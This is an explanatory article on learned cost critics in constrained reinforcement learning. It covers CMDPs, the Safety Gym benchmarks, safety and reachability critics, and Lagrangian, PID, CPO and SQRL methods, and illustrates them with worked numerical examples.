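# Learned cost critics: how constrained reinforcement learning agents represent hazards

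## Why an agent is given a separate signal for danger

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which marks unsafe steps, and limits the total cost the agent may accumulate. A cost critic is a neural network that learns to predict future cost. The agent can use these predictions to avoid a danger before reaching it, and they are the most direct record of what the agent has learned about danger.

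### Reinforcement learning in brief

At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment, s, and picks an action, a. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward r. For a robot crossing a room, the state might include its speed and its distance from nearby objects, the action might be the force on its wheels, and the reward might be how much closer it has moved to a target. The agent picks actions using a rule called its policy, written π. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network that outputs a probability distribution over actions, and training adjusts the network's weights.

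What counts is reward over the long run, so a step that looks poor now can be right if it leads somewhere good. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards weigh: a reward k steps away counts for γ^k of its face value. At the common setting of 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead still counts for about 37 percent. The value function gives the expected discounted total from a state onward:

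V^π(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], starting in s and following π.

The value of a state equals the expected reward of the next step plus γ times the expected value of the state that follows. This relation, the Bellman equation, lets an algorithm learn values from experience. The algorithm shifts its prediction for the current state toward the reward it received plus its discounted prediction for the next state.

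Many algorithms train two networks, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, and the critic approximates the value function. Training makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the critic predicted, and less likely if worse. A cost critic is a second critic that estimates future cost instead of future reward.

### Adding a limit on cost

The standard model for such problems is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, a reward function and a discount factor, together with a cost function c and a limit d, the cost budget. Two totals describe a policy:

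J_R(π) = E[ Σ γ^t r_t ] and J_C(π) = E[ Σ γ^t c_t ].

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) asks for a policy π that maximises expected return J_R(π) while keeping expected cost J_C(π) at or below a limit d. A CMDP can have several costs, each with its own limit. Some versions sum rewards and costs without discounting over an episode (one run of the task from start to finish).

A limit on average cost can make the best policy a random one. Suppose a robot has two routes to its target. The short one earns a reward of 10 at a cost of 50, the long one earns 5 at no cost, and the budget is an average cost of 25. Always taking the short route exceeds the budget, and always taking the long one leaves it unused. The best policy is to choose between them by tossing a fair coin, which gives an average reward of 7.5 and an average cost of 25. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) stress in *Exploration-Exploitation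 in Constrained MDPs* that when a limit rules out the policy that would otherwise be best, the best remaining policy may have to be random, and that the usual method of working backwards from the end and choosing the single best action in every state may fail.

The budget is also a limit on an average. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, object that an agent can commit violations in every episode and still satisfy a CMDP, as long as the total stays under the threshold. They consider this unsuitable for a self-driving car, where one collision is too many, so they limit the probability that an episode contains any violation. The two limits are related when each violation has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0. If the expected number of violations per episode is at most δ, the probability that an episode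 contains any violation is also at most δ. A budget of 0.05 therefore guarantees that at least 95 percent of episodes are free of violations, but a budget of 25 doesn't guarantee that any are.

### Cost, cost critic and cost model

Papers in this field use "cost" loosely, so it helps to distinguish three terms. The cost is the signal that the environment returns at each step. The cost critic is a network that predicts the long-run total cost under the current policy. A cost model is a network that predicts the cost of a single step when the environment doesn't provide it.

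A robot that is sliding toward a pit and can no longer stop has not fallen in yet, so the cost at this step is 0. An accurate cost model also outputs 0, because it estimates the cost of the current step. An accurate cost critic outputs a high number, because it predicts future cost and the fall is coming. When a critic trains on a cost model's labels, errors pass from the model to the critic but not back. The critic learns to forecast the labels, including the wrong ones, so even a perfect forecast of them would miss a danger that the cost model never marks.

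### Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

Much of the evidence on cost critics comes from one family of simulated tasks. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) introduced Safety Gym, a suite of 18 environments with safety costs and nine without, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. OpenAI's release announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), said the suite was meant to measure progress toward agents that respect safety constraints while they train. By 2022 it was one of the most popular public benchmarks in the field, according to the survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022). Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the suite in *Safety-Gymnasium*, using a physics interface that still receives updates. They added robots, tasks with several agents and tasks with camera input, and published an accompanying library of 16 algorithms.

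In the original Safety Gym suite, a simulated robot moves to a goal, presses buttons or pushes a box. The robots are Point, which turns and moves on a flat plane; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. Each task has three levels, ranging from no unsafe objects to many. The unsafe objects are fragile vases, fixed pillars, moving "gremlins", buttons that the robot should not press, and flat circles on the ground. Safety Gym calls only the circles "hazards", though the term generally means anything that produces cost. A robot can move through the circles, and the quickest route to the goal often crosses one.

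The robot senses its own motion and uses simulated lidar to detect the objects around it. In the first constrained level of the Goal task, eight circles and one vase are scattered over a square three units wide, and touching the vase incurs no cost, according to Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* documentation. The robot receives 16 lidar readings each for the goal, the circles and vases. Each lidar detects only one kind of object, as Safety-Gymnasium's *Objects* documentation explains, and the robot gets no overall map.

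This design affects what we can conclude about what a critic has learned. The layout changes randomly every episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a path. But the kinds of hazard stay the same, and each has its own labelled channel. A critic therefore has to learn how near and how fast is too dangerous, but not what a dangerous thing looks like. The existing lidars would not detect a new kind of object. Ray and colleagues also did not split the layouts into training and test sets, although their tools allow it. Camera input removes the labelled channels, so the vision tasks are a harder test of recognition.

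By default, Safety Gym assigns a cost of 1 to every step with an unsafe interaction and 0 to every other step. Episodes last 1,000 steps and the usual limit on total cost is 25, so an agent can spend 2.5 percent of its steps in violation and still count as safe. The cost function can be changed, and Safety-Gymnasium's *Geom* documentation gives a graded formula for circular hazards in which the cost grows as the robot nears the centre. With graded costs, the total no longer counts unsafe steps, so results from the two settings are not directly comparable.

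In these tasks, agents that incur less cost also earn less reward. On the Goal task with the Point robot, Ji and colleagues measured an average reward of 26.3 and a cost of 48.2 for PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores cost. TRPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts a penalty on cost during training, kept the cost under the limit at 22.9, but its reward was 19.0. The loss of reward was much larger when the Car robot had to press buttons. PPO earned a reward of 15.7 with a cost of 399, while PPO-Lagrangian, the version with an adjustable penalty, cut the cost to 11.9 but earned a reward of only 0.1.

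### The case for keeping cost apart

Instead of using a second signal, a designer could subtract a fixed penalty from the reward whenever the agent does something unsafe. Ray and colleagues give two reasons against this. First, nobody can work out beforehand which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. An engineer can state a limit of 25 unsafe steps per thousand, but has to guess the penalty and train an agent to see its effect. A penalty that is too small produces an unsafe agent, and one that is too large can prevent the agent from learning anything. Second, even if a fixed penalty works well for the finished policy, it does not keep the agent within limits during training.

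In the two-route example, no guess at a fixed penalty makes the even mix the single best choice. At 0.1 per unit of cost, both routes are worth 5 and the agent has no reason to prefer either. With a lower penalty it always takes the short route and exceeds the budget, and with a higher one it always takes the long route. Chen and colleagues note more generally that a fixed penalty weight is not guaranteed to give the solution of the constrained problem.

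Ray and colleagues also observe that safety requirements tend to have a threshold beyond which reducing cost further does not make the system meaningfully safer. A budget expresses this threshold directly. They conjecture that knowledge of what to avoid will transfer between tasks better than knowledge of what to do. For example, a rule against striking people applies whatever the robot is assembling. They offered no experiment to support this, and a critic's predictions depend on the policy and the surroundings as well as on the rule.

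One objection to the approach is that a wrong cost function is as dangerous as a wrong reward function, so constraints only move the problem of specifying what people want. Ray and colleagues accept that someone must still specify the cost, but answer that methods for learning rewards from human judgements can also learn costs.

Algorithms that are given a limit can also fail to stay within it. In Ray and colleagues' benchmark, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which is designed to respect the limit at every update, exceeded it in almost every environment. The two algorithms with adjustable penalties mostly stayed within the limit, but earned 24 and 33 percent of the reward that unconstrained PPO earned. With adjustable penalties, the designer no longer has to guess the penalty but still has to tune the procedure that finds it. Ji and colleagues found these methods sensitive to the penalty's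 starting value and to how fast it adjusts. A high starting value makes exploration safer but can get in the way of the task, and fast adjustment makes training swing back and forth.

### The case for a single reward

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, argue that a better reward function can do the job alone. Their aim differs from that of a CMDP. They want a policy that makes the probability of ending in an unsafe state as low as possible, with no allowance to spend. For that aim the penalty need not be exact, only large enough, and they derive a size that suffices:

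penalty = min{ R_MIN, (R_MIN − R_MAX) · D / C }.

R_MIN and R_MAX are the lowest and highest rewards in the task. D, the diameter, is the longest expected time before an episode ends, over all starting points and policies. C, the controllability, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely.

A chain of four states illustrates the formula. Every step earns −1 until the agent reaches a final state, and staying there earns 0. From the start, one action leads to an unsafe final state in one step, and the other leads to the goal in two. If entering the unsafe state also earns −1, the agent does best to go there, for a total of −1 instead of −2. The penalty has to fall below −2 to reverse that choice, and the formula gives exactly −2, with R_MIN = −1, R_MAX = 0, D = 2 and C = 1. Randomness in the agent's movements lowers C, so the penalty must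 be larger. A milder penalty can be enough where the goal is nearer than the danger, so the converse that Nangue Tasse and colleagues state, that any milder penalty leaves the best policy unsafe, is too strong as a general claim.

An agent in an unknown environment cannot compute D or C, so the practical algorithm tracks the lowest and highest values that the ordinary reward critic has predicted and uses the gap between them as the penalty. Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) use the same rule in *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* and point out that it adds no settings to tune and works with any base algorithm.

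Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested the method on Safety Gym's Goal task, modified so that touching a hazard ended the episode. Over ten training runs, their agent failed far less often than CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian, both with a budget of 0, but it also earned less reward. The result is good evidence for tasks in which any contact is a disaster. It provides little evidence about the usual benchmark, where an agent may pass through a hazard and carry on, because the theory covers only unsafe states that end the episode. The method also cannot yet rank harms, so it treats breaking a vase the same as hitting a child, and the resulting policies are very cautious.

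Other work uses penalties to handle constraints. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani et al., 2025) shows that penalties can approximate a problem with strict safety constraints as closely as one likes. Jiang, Mai and colleagues handle budgets by adding cost to the agent's state and penalising only trajectories that break the constraint. They do this because methods that rely on cost estimates turn out either too aggressive or too conservative.

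All of these methods still require a way to identify danger. The ROSARL algorithm needs a label for each unsafe state, though the designer no longer has to choose the size of the penalty. Its single critic also mixes danger with reward, so a low value could mean either a likely crash or just a long drive to the goal. A separate cost critic gives a prediction of danger alone, which an engineer can inspect and an algorithm can act on without considering the task.

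## What a cost critic predicts

Papers on safe reinforcement learning use the word "critic" for estimates of several quantities, including the expected number of unsafe steps, the chance of any violation, and the closest approach to a hazard. Each reduces future danger to one number, but they can give very different assessments of the same situation.

Suppose an agent stands in a corridor, three steps from a hazard. At each of these steps, the agent either moves towards the hazard, with probability p, or leaves the corridor for good. Crossing the hazard takes ten steps, each with a cost of 1, and then the agent leaves. The agent reaches the hazard with probability 0.2³ = 0.008 under a cautious policy with p = 0.2, and 0.9³ = 0.729 under a reckless policy with p = 0.9. The discount factor γ is 0.95.

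### Expected cost

The standard cost critic for a CMDP predicts the expected discounted sum of future costs. Its recursion is the Bellman equation with cost in place of reward, where s′ is the next state:

V^π(s) = c(s) + γ E[ V^π(s′) ].

Many critics also take an action as input. Such a critic, written Q(s, a), estimates the expected total if the agent takes action a now and follows π afterwards.

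In the corridor, the undiscounted expected cost is 0.08 for the cautious policy and 7.29 for the reckless one, ten times each policy's probability of reaching the hazard. With discounting, the ten steps of the crossing have a total cost of 1 + γ + … + γ⁹ = 8.03, measured from when the agent enters the hazard. Each step further back multiplies this by γp, so the expected cost from the starting point is 0.055 for the cautious policy and 5.02 for the reckless one.

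Expected cost combines how likely a violation is with how long it lasts. A value of 0.08 could mean a 0.8 percent chance of ten unsafe steps or an 8 percent chance of one. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) counts this as an advantage, because a sum reflecting both the size and frequency of violations gives the agent more to learn from. Combining them is a drawback when the first unsafe step is already a disaster, however long the violation lasts.

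### The chance of a violation

A safety critic ignores everything after the first violation. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, use this recursion:

Q^π(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γ E[ Q^π(s′, a′) ].

Here c is 1 if the current state is unsafe and 0 otherwise, and a′ is the policy's next action. In an unsafe state the factor (1 − c) is zero, so the value is 1 whatever comes next. In a safe state the value is γ times the expected value at the next step. The equation matches the paper's assumption that an episode ends at the first violation.

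Averaged over the policy's actions, the value in the corridor is 1 at the hazard, γp one step before it, (γp)² two steps before it and (γp)³ at the starting point. The value at the starting point is about 0.007 for the cautious policy and 0.625 for the reckless one, and it no longer depends on the length of the crossing.

With γ = 1, the recursion would give the true probability of a violation, 0.008 or 0.729. Discounting lowers these figures, so the discounted output understates the risk if read as a probability.

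One reason to keep the discount is that the undiscounted probability is often uninformative over a long enough future. Jang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *EigenSafe*, write the chance of staying safe for t steps as Z(t, s). It starts at 1 in safe states and 0 in unsafe ones, and follows

Z(t + 1, s) = E[ Z(t, s′) ].

They note that over an infinite horizon the chance of staying safe is typically zero everywhere, unless some policy can make the system safe with certainty. The corridor avoids this problem because the agent leaves for good. If the agent kept coming back, even the cautious policy would have a 55 percent chance of at least one violation in 100 visits. That chance would approach 100 percent as the visits continued, so every starting point would look equally bad.

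Jang and colleagues propose learning how quickly the probability of survival shrinks. After many steps, the survival probability Z(t, s) is approximately proportional to φ(s)ρ^t. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that probability that remains after each further step, so it measures the safety of the policy as a whole. The function φ gives each state's relative safety under that policy.

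### The time until the first violation

The constraint decay function starts from time instead of probability. If N is the number of steps until the first violation, the function is

F^π(s) = E[ γ^N ].

A state that is already unsafe has N = 0 and a value of 1. If no violation occurs, N is infinite and γ^N is 0. In the corridor, N is 3 with probability p³ and infinite otherwise, so the value is γ³p³, the discounted chance of a violation.

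The match isn't special to the corridor. In a safe state, the first violation is one step further away than it will be from the next state, so N = 1 + N′ and γ^N = γ · γ^N′. Taking the average gives F^π(s) = γE[F^π(s′)]. Including the unsafe states, where F is 1, gives

F^π(s) = c + (1 − c) γ E[ F^π(s′) ],

which is the safety critic's recursion. For γ below 1 it has only one solution, so the two functions are identical.

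*The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) still distinguishes the two functions by use, describing the safety critic as an estimate of probability in random systems and the constraint decay function as a way to mark out safe regions in deterministic ones. *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (Yang, Teh and colleagues, 2026) removes even that difference by defining the decay function for random policies as well. A high output can therefore mean that a violation is likely, that it is close, or both. Critics that predict the whole distribution of the time to a cost can distinguish how likely a violation is from how close it is.

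The recursion can also use the worst case over next states instead of the average. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) does this for an agent whose model of its environment is uncertain. At each step, the recursion takes the most dangerous next state the model allows, then the safest action available in that state.

### The worst point on the path

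Hamilton-Jacobi reachability comes from robust control theory, and it starts from a graded measure of danger, h(s). A positive h means that the state is unsafe, and a negative h shows how much margin remains. (Some papers reverse the signs.) For a policy in a deterministic system, the safety value is the highest h anywhere along its path:

V^π(s) = max over t of h(s_t) = max{ h(s), V^π(s′) }.

For the best possible policy, the recursion picks the safest action at every step:

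V*(s) = max{ h(s), min over a of V*(s′) }.

In the corridor, let h be +1 inside the hazard and minus the number of steps to the hazard elsewhere. The best policy moves away from the hazard at once, so the worst point on its path is the starting point, and V* is −3. The state therefore counts as safe whether the agent's actual policy is cautious or reckless. If we instead use the worst path the actual policy might take, the value is +1 for both policies, because both sometimes enter the hazard. Under either definition, a policy with a 0.8 percent risk gets the same value as one with a 73 percent risk.

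This result depends on the agent choosing p. If a gust of wind pushed the agent forward with probability p regardless of its action, no policy could rule out a violation. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) gives the general form, in which the agent picks the best controls and an opponent picks the worst disturbances within set bounds. In this form, a wind that can push the agent at every step would make the starting point unsafe, even if three pushes in a row were very rare. Ganai and colleagues acknowledge that preparing for the worst disturbance can make an agent too cautious.

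The traditional way to compute these values is to divide the state space into a grid. The work grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and Ganai and colleagues put the practical limit at about six. Learning the value with a neural network avoids the grid, but the worst-case recursion, unlike an ordinary discounted one, is not a contraction. A contraction brings any two guesses closer together by at least a fixed factor each time it is applied, so repeated updates lead to a single answer.

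Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a discounted version that does:

V^π(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ max{ h(s), V^π(s′) }.

Here γ acts as the probability that the episode continues. As γ approaches 1, the solution approaches the true worst case. When γ is lower, even the sign of the solution can be wrong. For example, a policy that always walks straight into the hazard has a true value of +1 at any distance. With γ = 0.95, its discounted value is 0.57 three steps away and 0.07 five steps away, but −0.23 six steps away, so a certain violation looks safe. With γ = 0.99, the sign first becomes wrong at 14 steps.

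Two papers from 2026 address this problem. In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) look ahead a random number of steps and take the worst danger observed. One setting keeps the recursion a contraction and another controls how close the answer comes to the true worst case, so improving accuracy no longer risks instability. They used the method to predict falls and collisions for walking policies on a humanoid robot, and it located the boundary of the safe region better than the one-step version.

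In *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026) multiply each future margin by a positive discount that shrinks with time. This can't turn a positive margin into a negative one, and they prove that the resulting recursion is a contraction with the correct solution. But over an unlimited horizon, the discounted margins of a path that never meets the hazard shrink towards zero. Every safe state therefore has a value of exactly zero, and the value no longer measures how much room is left.

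### A binary value

The last kind of critic has only two outputs. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, assign a state and action the value 1 if the policy has any chance of reaching an unsafe state from there, and 0 otherwise. For the best policy in a deterministic environment, the recursion is

b*(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · min over a′ of b*(s′, a′).

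An action is unsafe if the current state is unsafe or if every action available in the next state is unsafe.

Since it has no discount, this recursion isn't a contraction either, and it can have several solutions. One useless solution is a critic that outputs 1 everywhere, which satisfies the equation because the right-hand side is then also 1 everywhere. An agent that relied on this critic would treat every action as forbidden, and further updates would never correct the mistake. A discount removes this false solution, because each update multiplies the value of every safe state by γ until only the danger from real violations remains.

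The values in the corridor depend on the value of the place the agent goes when it leaves. The agent stays there for good, so the recursion only requires that place's value to equal itself, which both 0 and 1 satisfy. If the value is 0, the critic rates all three cells in front of the hazard as safe too, because the agent can leave from each of them, but if it is 1, the critic rates the whole corridor as unsafe. Setting that value to 0 rules out the false solution. Castellano and colleagues' algorithm also trains on a set of states known in advance to be safe, and they observed that this helped keep the network from collapsing to 1 everywhere.

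They also prove that every other solution identifies a region in which the agent can stay safe forever, and which it cannot enter from outside. This region may leave out some safe states. If a building had two hazard-free rooms with no door between them, a critic that labeled one room safe and the other unsafe could still be a solution. But no solution labels a state safe if the agent cannot avoid a hazard from there. This guarantee applies to exact solutions in deterministic systems. For trained networks, the evidence is a preliminary test on a simulated pendulum, where the method outperformed the discounted critic of Fisac and colleagues.

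### Failure set, feasible region and backward reachable tube

The different critics correspond to different sets of states. The failure set contains the states that are themselves unsafe. The backward reachable tube contains the failure set and all states from which the agent can no longer avoid it. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) distinguish failure that has already happened from failure that is inevitable. They add that the tube, unlike the failure set, depends on how the system moves, which matters for constraints learned from demonstrations.

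The feasible region of a policy is the set of states from which that policy never causes a violation. The largest feasible region contains every state from which at least one policy can stay safe forever, so it is everything outside the tube. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) calls this largest region the viability kernel. The feasible region of any one policy lies inside it and is usually smaller.

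A car driving towards a wall at 10 metres per second shows how these sets differ. The failure set is contact with the wall. If the brakes can slow the car by 5 metres per second every second, it needs 10 metres to stop, so the tube covers the last 10 metres. A policy that always brakes at half strength needs 20 metres. Between 10 and 20 metres from the wall, the car is outside this policy's feasible region but inside the largest one, because it will crash under this policy but could still stop with full braking. The failure set stays the same when the speed or road surface changes, but the tube can grow. At 20 metres per second, it covers the last 40 metres. On ice that cuts the braking to 1 metre per second every second, it covers the last 50 metres even at the original speed.

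In the corridor, the agent can leave from any cell, so the tube contains only the failure set. The feasible regions of the cautious and reckless policies both exclude all three cells in front of the hazard, because either policy might continue into the hazard.

The term "backward reachable tube" has a second meaning. El-Hajj and colleagues develop their theory for a target that the agent wants to reach, and their tube contains every state from which the agent *can* reach the target. All three cells would belong to that tube. When the target is a hazard, the tube contains the states from which the agent cannot avoid reaching it.

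Yang, Zheng and colleagues call a function a feasibility function if it is zero or less exactly where a policy is feasible. *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also uses this idea. Expected cost, the constraint decay function and the worst-case value are all feasibility functions. They identify the same states as completely safe under a policy but assign different values to the rest.

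A neural network rarely outputs exactly zero, so the boundary depends on a threshold. Yang, Teh and colleagues treat a constraint decay value of up to 0.1 as feasible. Under the cautious policy, the three corridor cells have values of 0.007, 0.036 and 0.19, so the first two would count as feasible even though the policy can reach the hazard from both. Under the reckless policy, none of the cells would.

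### How the policy enters the prediction

The table gives the values at the start of the corridor. The last column is for a policy that leaves at once, which is the safest choice.

| Quantity | Cautious policy (p = 0.2) | Reckless policy (p = 0.9) | Safest policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost, undiscounted | 0.08 | 7.29 | 0 |
| Expected cost, γ = 0.95 | 0.055 | 5.02 | 0 |
| Probability of a violation | 0.008 | 0.729 | 0 |
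| Discounted chance of a violation, or constraint decay function | 0.007 | 0.625 | 0 |
| Worst-case value | +1 | +1 | −3 |
| Binary value | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Although the hazard and the agent's position are the same in every column, the discounted chance of a violation is 91 times as high for the reckless policy as for the cautious one. For most cost critics, the correct output depends on the policy as well as the hazard. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes the same point about the worst-case value of a given policy.

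A cost critic's prediction still depends on the policy when the first action is specified. If the agent's first action is a step towards the hazard, the discounted chance of a violation is 0.034 when the cautious policy chooses the later steps and 0.694 when the reckless one does. A low value for an action can mean that the action is harmless, or that the policy usually corrects for it afterwards.

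The costs a critic should predict therefore change as the policy changes during training. Yang, Zheng and colleagues explain that a policy with random initial weights often acts unsafely, so its feasible region starts small and expands with training. In their emergency braking example, a policy trained for 50 steps violated the safety constraint, while one trained for 10,000 steps stayed safe. An accurate critic would rate many states as dangerous under the early policy but safe under the later one, even though the obstacle and brakes were the same. Conversely, if an agent in the corridor became more reckless in pursuit of reward, a critic trained on its cautious phase would greatly underestimate the danger.

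Other critics estimate the quantity in the last column. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) defines its safety value as the worst violation along a path, minimised over all policies, and uses it to identify the largest feasible region. When there are too many possible actions to compare one by one, the algorithm needs another way to find the safest. *FAITH* (2026) trains a second policy, a backup actor, to propose actions with little harm, and the critic uses those proposals to estimate the value of the next state. The critic's output doesn't depend on the policy that pursues the task, but it does depend on how good the backup actor is. If the backup actor misses a way to avoid harm, the critic will wrongly rate the state as one where harm is unavoidable.

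A critic of the safest policy can also be correct without indicating that the agent is about to enter a hazard. In the corridor, its worst-case value rises from −3 to −2 to −1 as the agent approaches the hazard, and is still negative, which means safe, in the cell next to it. An agent following the reckless policy has a 90 percent chance of entering the hazard on its next step from that cell.

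## How the critic's prediction changes what the agent does

A cost critic's prediction affects behaviour only through the algorithm that uses it. Some algorithms use the prediction during training to change which actions the policy prefers, while others use it when the agent is running to check each action before it happens. Some methods need the critic to predict accurately how cost differs between actions in the same state. Others need the prediction to be accurate at a threshold or on average. A critic can be accurate in one of these ways and inaccurate in the others.

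### An adjustable penalty

Lagrangian methods fold the cost limit into the training objective. They subtract the excess cost from the reward, with a weight λ called the Lagrange multiplier:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ( J_C(π) − d ).

Training alternates between two updates. One changes the policy to increase L. The other changes the multiplier:

λ ← max{ 0, λ + α( J_C(π) − d ) },

where α is a small step size. The multiplier rises while the agent exceeds the cost budget d and falls while the agent is under it.

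The algorithm uses the critic's prediction when it updates the policy. For each action in the training data, it estimates a reward advantage A_R, which is how much more reward the action leads to than the policy's average in that state. It estimates a cost advantage A_C in the same way. The update makes the action more likely if A_R − λA_C is positive and less likely if it is negative, where λ is the weight on cost. Suppose cutting a corner has a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 0.5. The result is 1.5 with λ = 1, so the agent cuts corners more often, but −0.5 with λ = 5, so it cuts them less often.

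The policy update depends only on differences in predicted cost between actions, so a critic that underestimates every action's cost by the same amount produces the same update as an accurate one. If the critic halves every cost advantage, the multiplier can compensate by doubling. But if the critic predicts the same cost for safe and dangerous actions, increasing the multiplier does not steer the policy away from the dangerous ones.

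The Lagrange multiplier is adjusted using the policy's average cost. An algorithm that collects new episodes for every update can measure this average directly, while one that reuses old data may take it from the critic. If the critic's predictions are too low everywhere, the multiplier stops rising while the agent is still over budget. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) reports underestimated costs early in training on navigation tasks with sparse obstacles, where the agent also exceeded its budget.

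### Why the penalty swings

With the standard update, cost often swings above and below the budget during training. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) attributes this to the multiplier being a running total of past excesses. Suppose the budget is 25, α is 0.01 and λ starts at 0. If the cost is 45, 35, 25 and 15 at four successive updates, λ becomes 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. λ is as high at a cost of 15 as it was at 45, so the agent keeps giving up reward to reduce a cost that is already below the budget. The multiplier then falls too far, and the cost rises above the budget again.

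Control engineers call a rule that acts on a running total "integral control". Stooke and colleagues add the two other terms of a standard PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller. If e is the current excess, J_C(π) − d, the multiplier becomes

λ = max{ 0, K_P · e + K_I · (sum of all e so far) + K_D · (change in e) },

where the designer chooses the three weights K. With K_P and K_I at 0.01 and K_D at 0, the same four costs give multipliers of 0.4, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, so the penalty eases as soon as the agent is under budget. The derivative term raises the penalty while cost is climbing, even before it reaches the limit, though Stooke and colleagues warn that this can cause instability. On a Safety Gym task in which the Doggo robot presses buttons, their controller damped swings that had lasted throughout training under the standard rule.

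Later comparisons are less favourable to the PID rule. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between it and TRPO-Lagrangian, even after a lot of tuning. When the Car robot drove to a goal, PID had a lower average cost during training (13.7 against 16.7) but a higher 99th percentile (83 against 64). In *SGPC* (2026), which applies both rules to an algorithm that learns from old data, PID reduced the cost from 390 to 79 in one comparison and raised it from 7 to 28 in another. Both rules change only the weight on the critic's predictions, so neither can correct a bad slope in those predictions.

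### Checking the budget before each update

A multiplier reacts after the agent has exceeded the budget. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, instead predict the cost of a new policy before adopting it. Among policies close to the current one, π_k, their algorithm, CPO, picks the one with the highest expected reward advantage that satisfies

J_C(π_k) + E[ A_C(s, a) ] / (1 − γ) ≤ d.

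The left-hand side is the current policy's cost plus the predicted change. The cost advantage is averaged over states that the current policy visits and actions that the new policy would take there. Dividing by 1 − γ turns this per-step average into a discounted total. If the current cost is 20, the budget is 25 and γ is 0.99, the new policy's average cost advantage can be at most 0.05.

A new policy may visit different states, so the prediction is reliable only for small changes. CPO therefore also caps the average KL divergence between the two policies, a measure of how far their action probabilities differ, at a value δ. This limit defines the "trust region". Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy then exceeds the budget by at most

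√(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the size of the new policy's largest average cost advantage in any state. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 1,400 times ε. Even an ε of 0.1 would allow an excess of 140, so the guarantee is weak at the settings people use. It also assumes exact advantages, and a learned critic supplies only estimates.

A constant error in the critic cancels out in CPO, as it does in the Lagrangian policy update, but a scaling error doesn't. If the critic halves every cost advantage, CPO underestimates the increase in cost by half, and the updated policy can exceed the budget. The next measurement of J_C shows the excess only after the agent has incurred it. Errors like this may contribute to CPO's poor results in Ray and colleagues' benchmark.

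### Rejecting actions above a threshold

Changing the policy makes dangerous actions rarer but doesn't block any particular one. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) added a check before each action. Its method, SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning), draws several candidate actions from the policy and discards those whose predicted chance of failure is above a threshold. It then picks from the rest, favouring those to which the policy assigns higher probability. If no candidate passes, the agent takes the one with the lowest predicted risk. A Lagrangian term also trains the policy to propose fewer actions that the check would reject.

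The agent first trains on an easier task in a setting where failures are acceptable, such as a simulator. There it picks actions with a predicted risk just below the threshold, which provides data near the boundary between accepted and rejected actions. The critic learns mainly from recent episodes, because data from an early, unskilled policy would make it overestimate the risk of safe actions that the policy often followed with unsafe ones. The agent then moves to a harder task with the critic already trained.

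Srinivasan and colleagues tested this in three simulations:

- A point robot had to reach a goal across a narrow bridge between two lava pits, with random noise in its movements. It fell about 1 percent of the time while learning the final task.
- A four-legged robot that had practised at 0.3 metres per second had to run at 0.4. It fell about 5 percent of the time, roughly a third as often as an agent with no safety critic.
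- A robot hand that had practised quarter turns of a cube had to turn it an eighth further. It dropped the cube less often than any other method, but the agent without a safety critic performed the task better.

These rates leave out the failures during practice, which lasted 500,000 steps for the running robot and a million for the hand.

Under a rejection rule, the critic only has to place an action's risk on the correct side of the threshold. If the threshold is 0.1 and an action's true risk is 0.5, the agent rejects the action whether the critic outputs 0.3 or 0.9, but accepts it if the critic outputs 0.09. In the bridge task, changing the threshold alone changed the route. The agent went around the lava at a threshold of 0.05 and crossed between the pits at 0.2.

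The threshold also determines how far ahead the check works, because the critic discounts future failures. SQRL's default settings were a threshold of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.7. An action certain to lead to failure in six steps then has a value of 0.7⁶ = 0.118, so the check rejects it, but if the failure is seven steps away, the value is 0.082 and the action passes. The running robot's episodes lasted 500 steps, so the check covered only a small part of the episode at a time.

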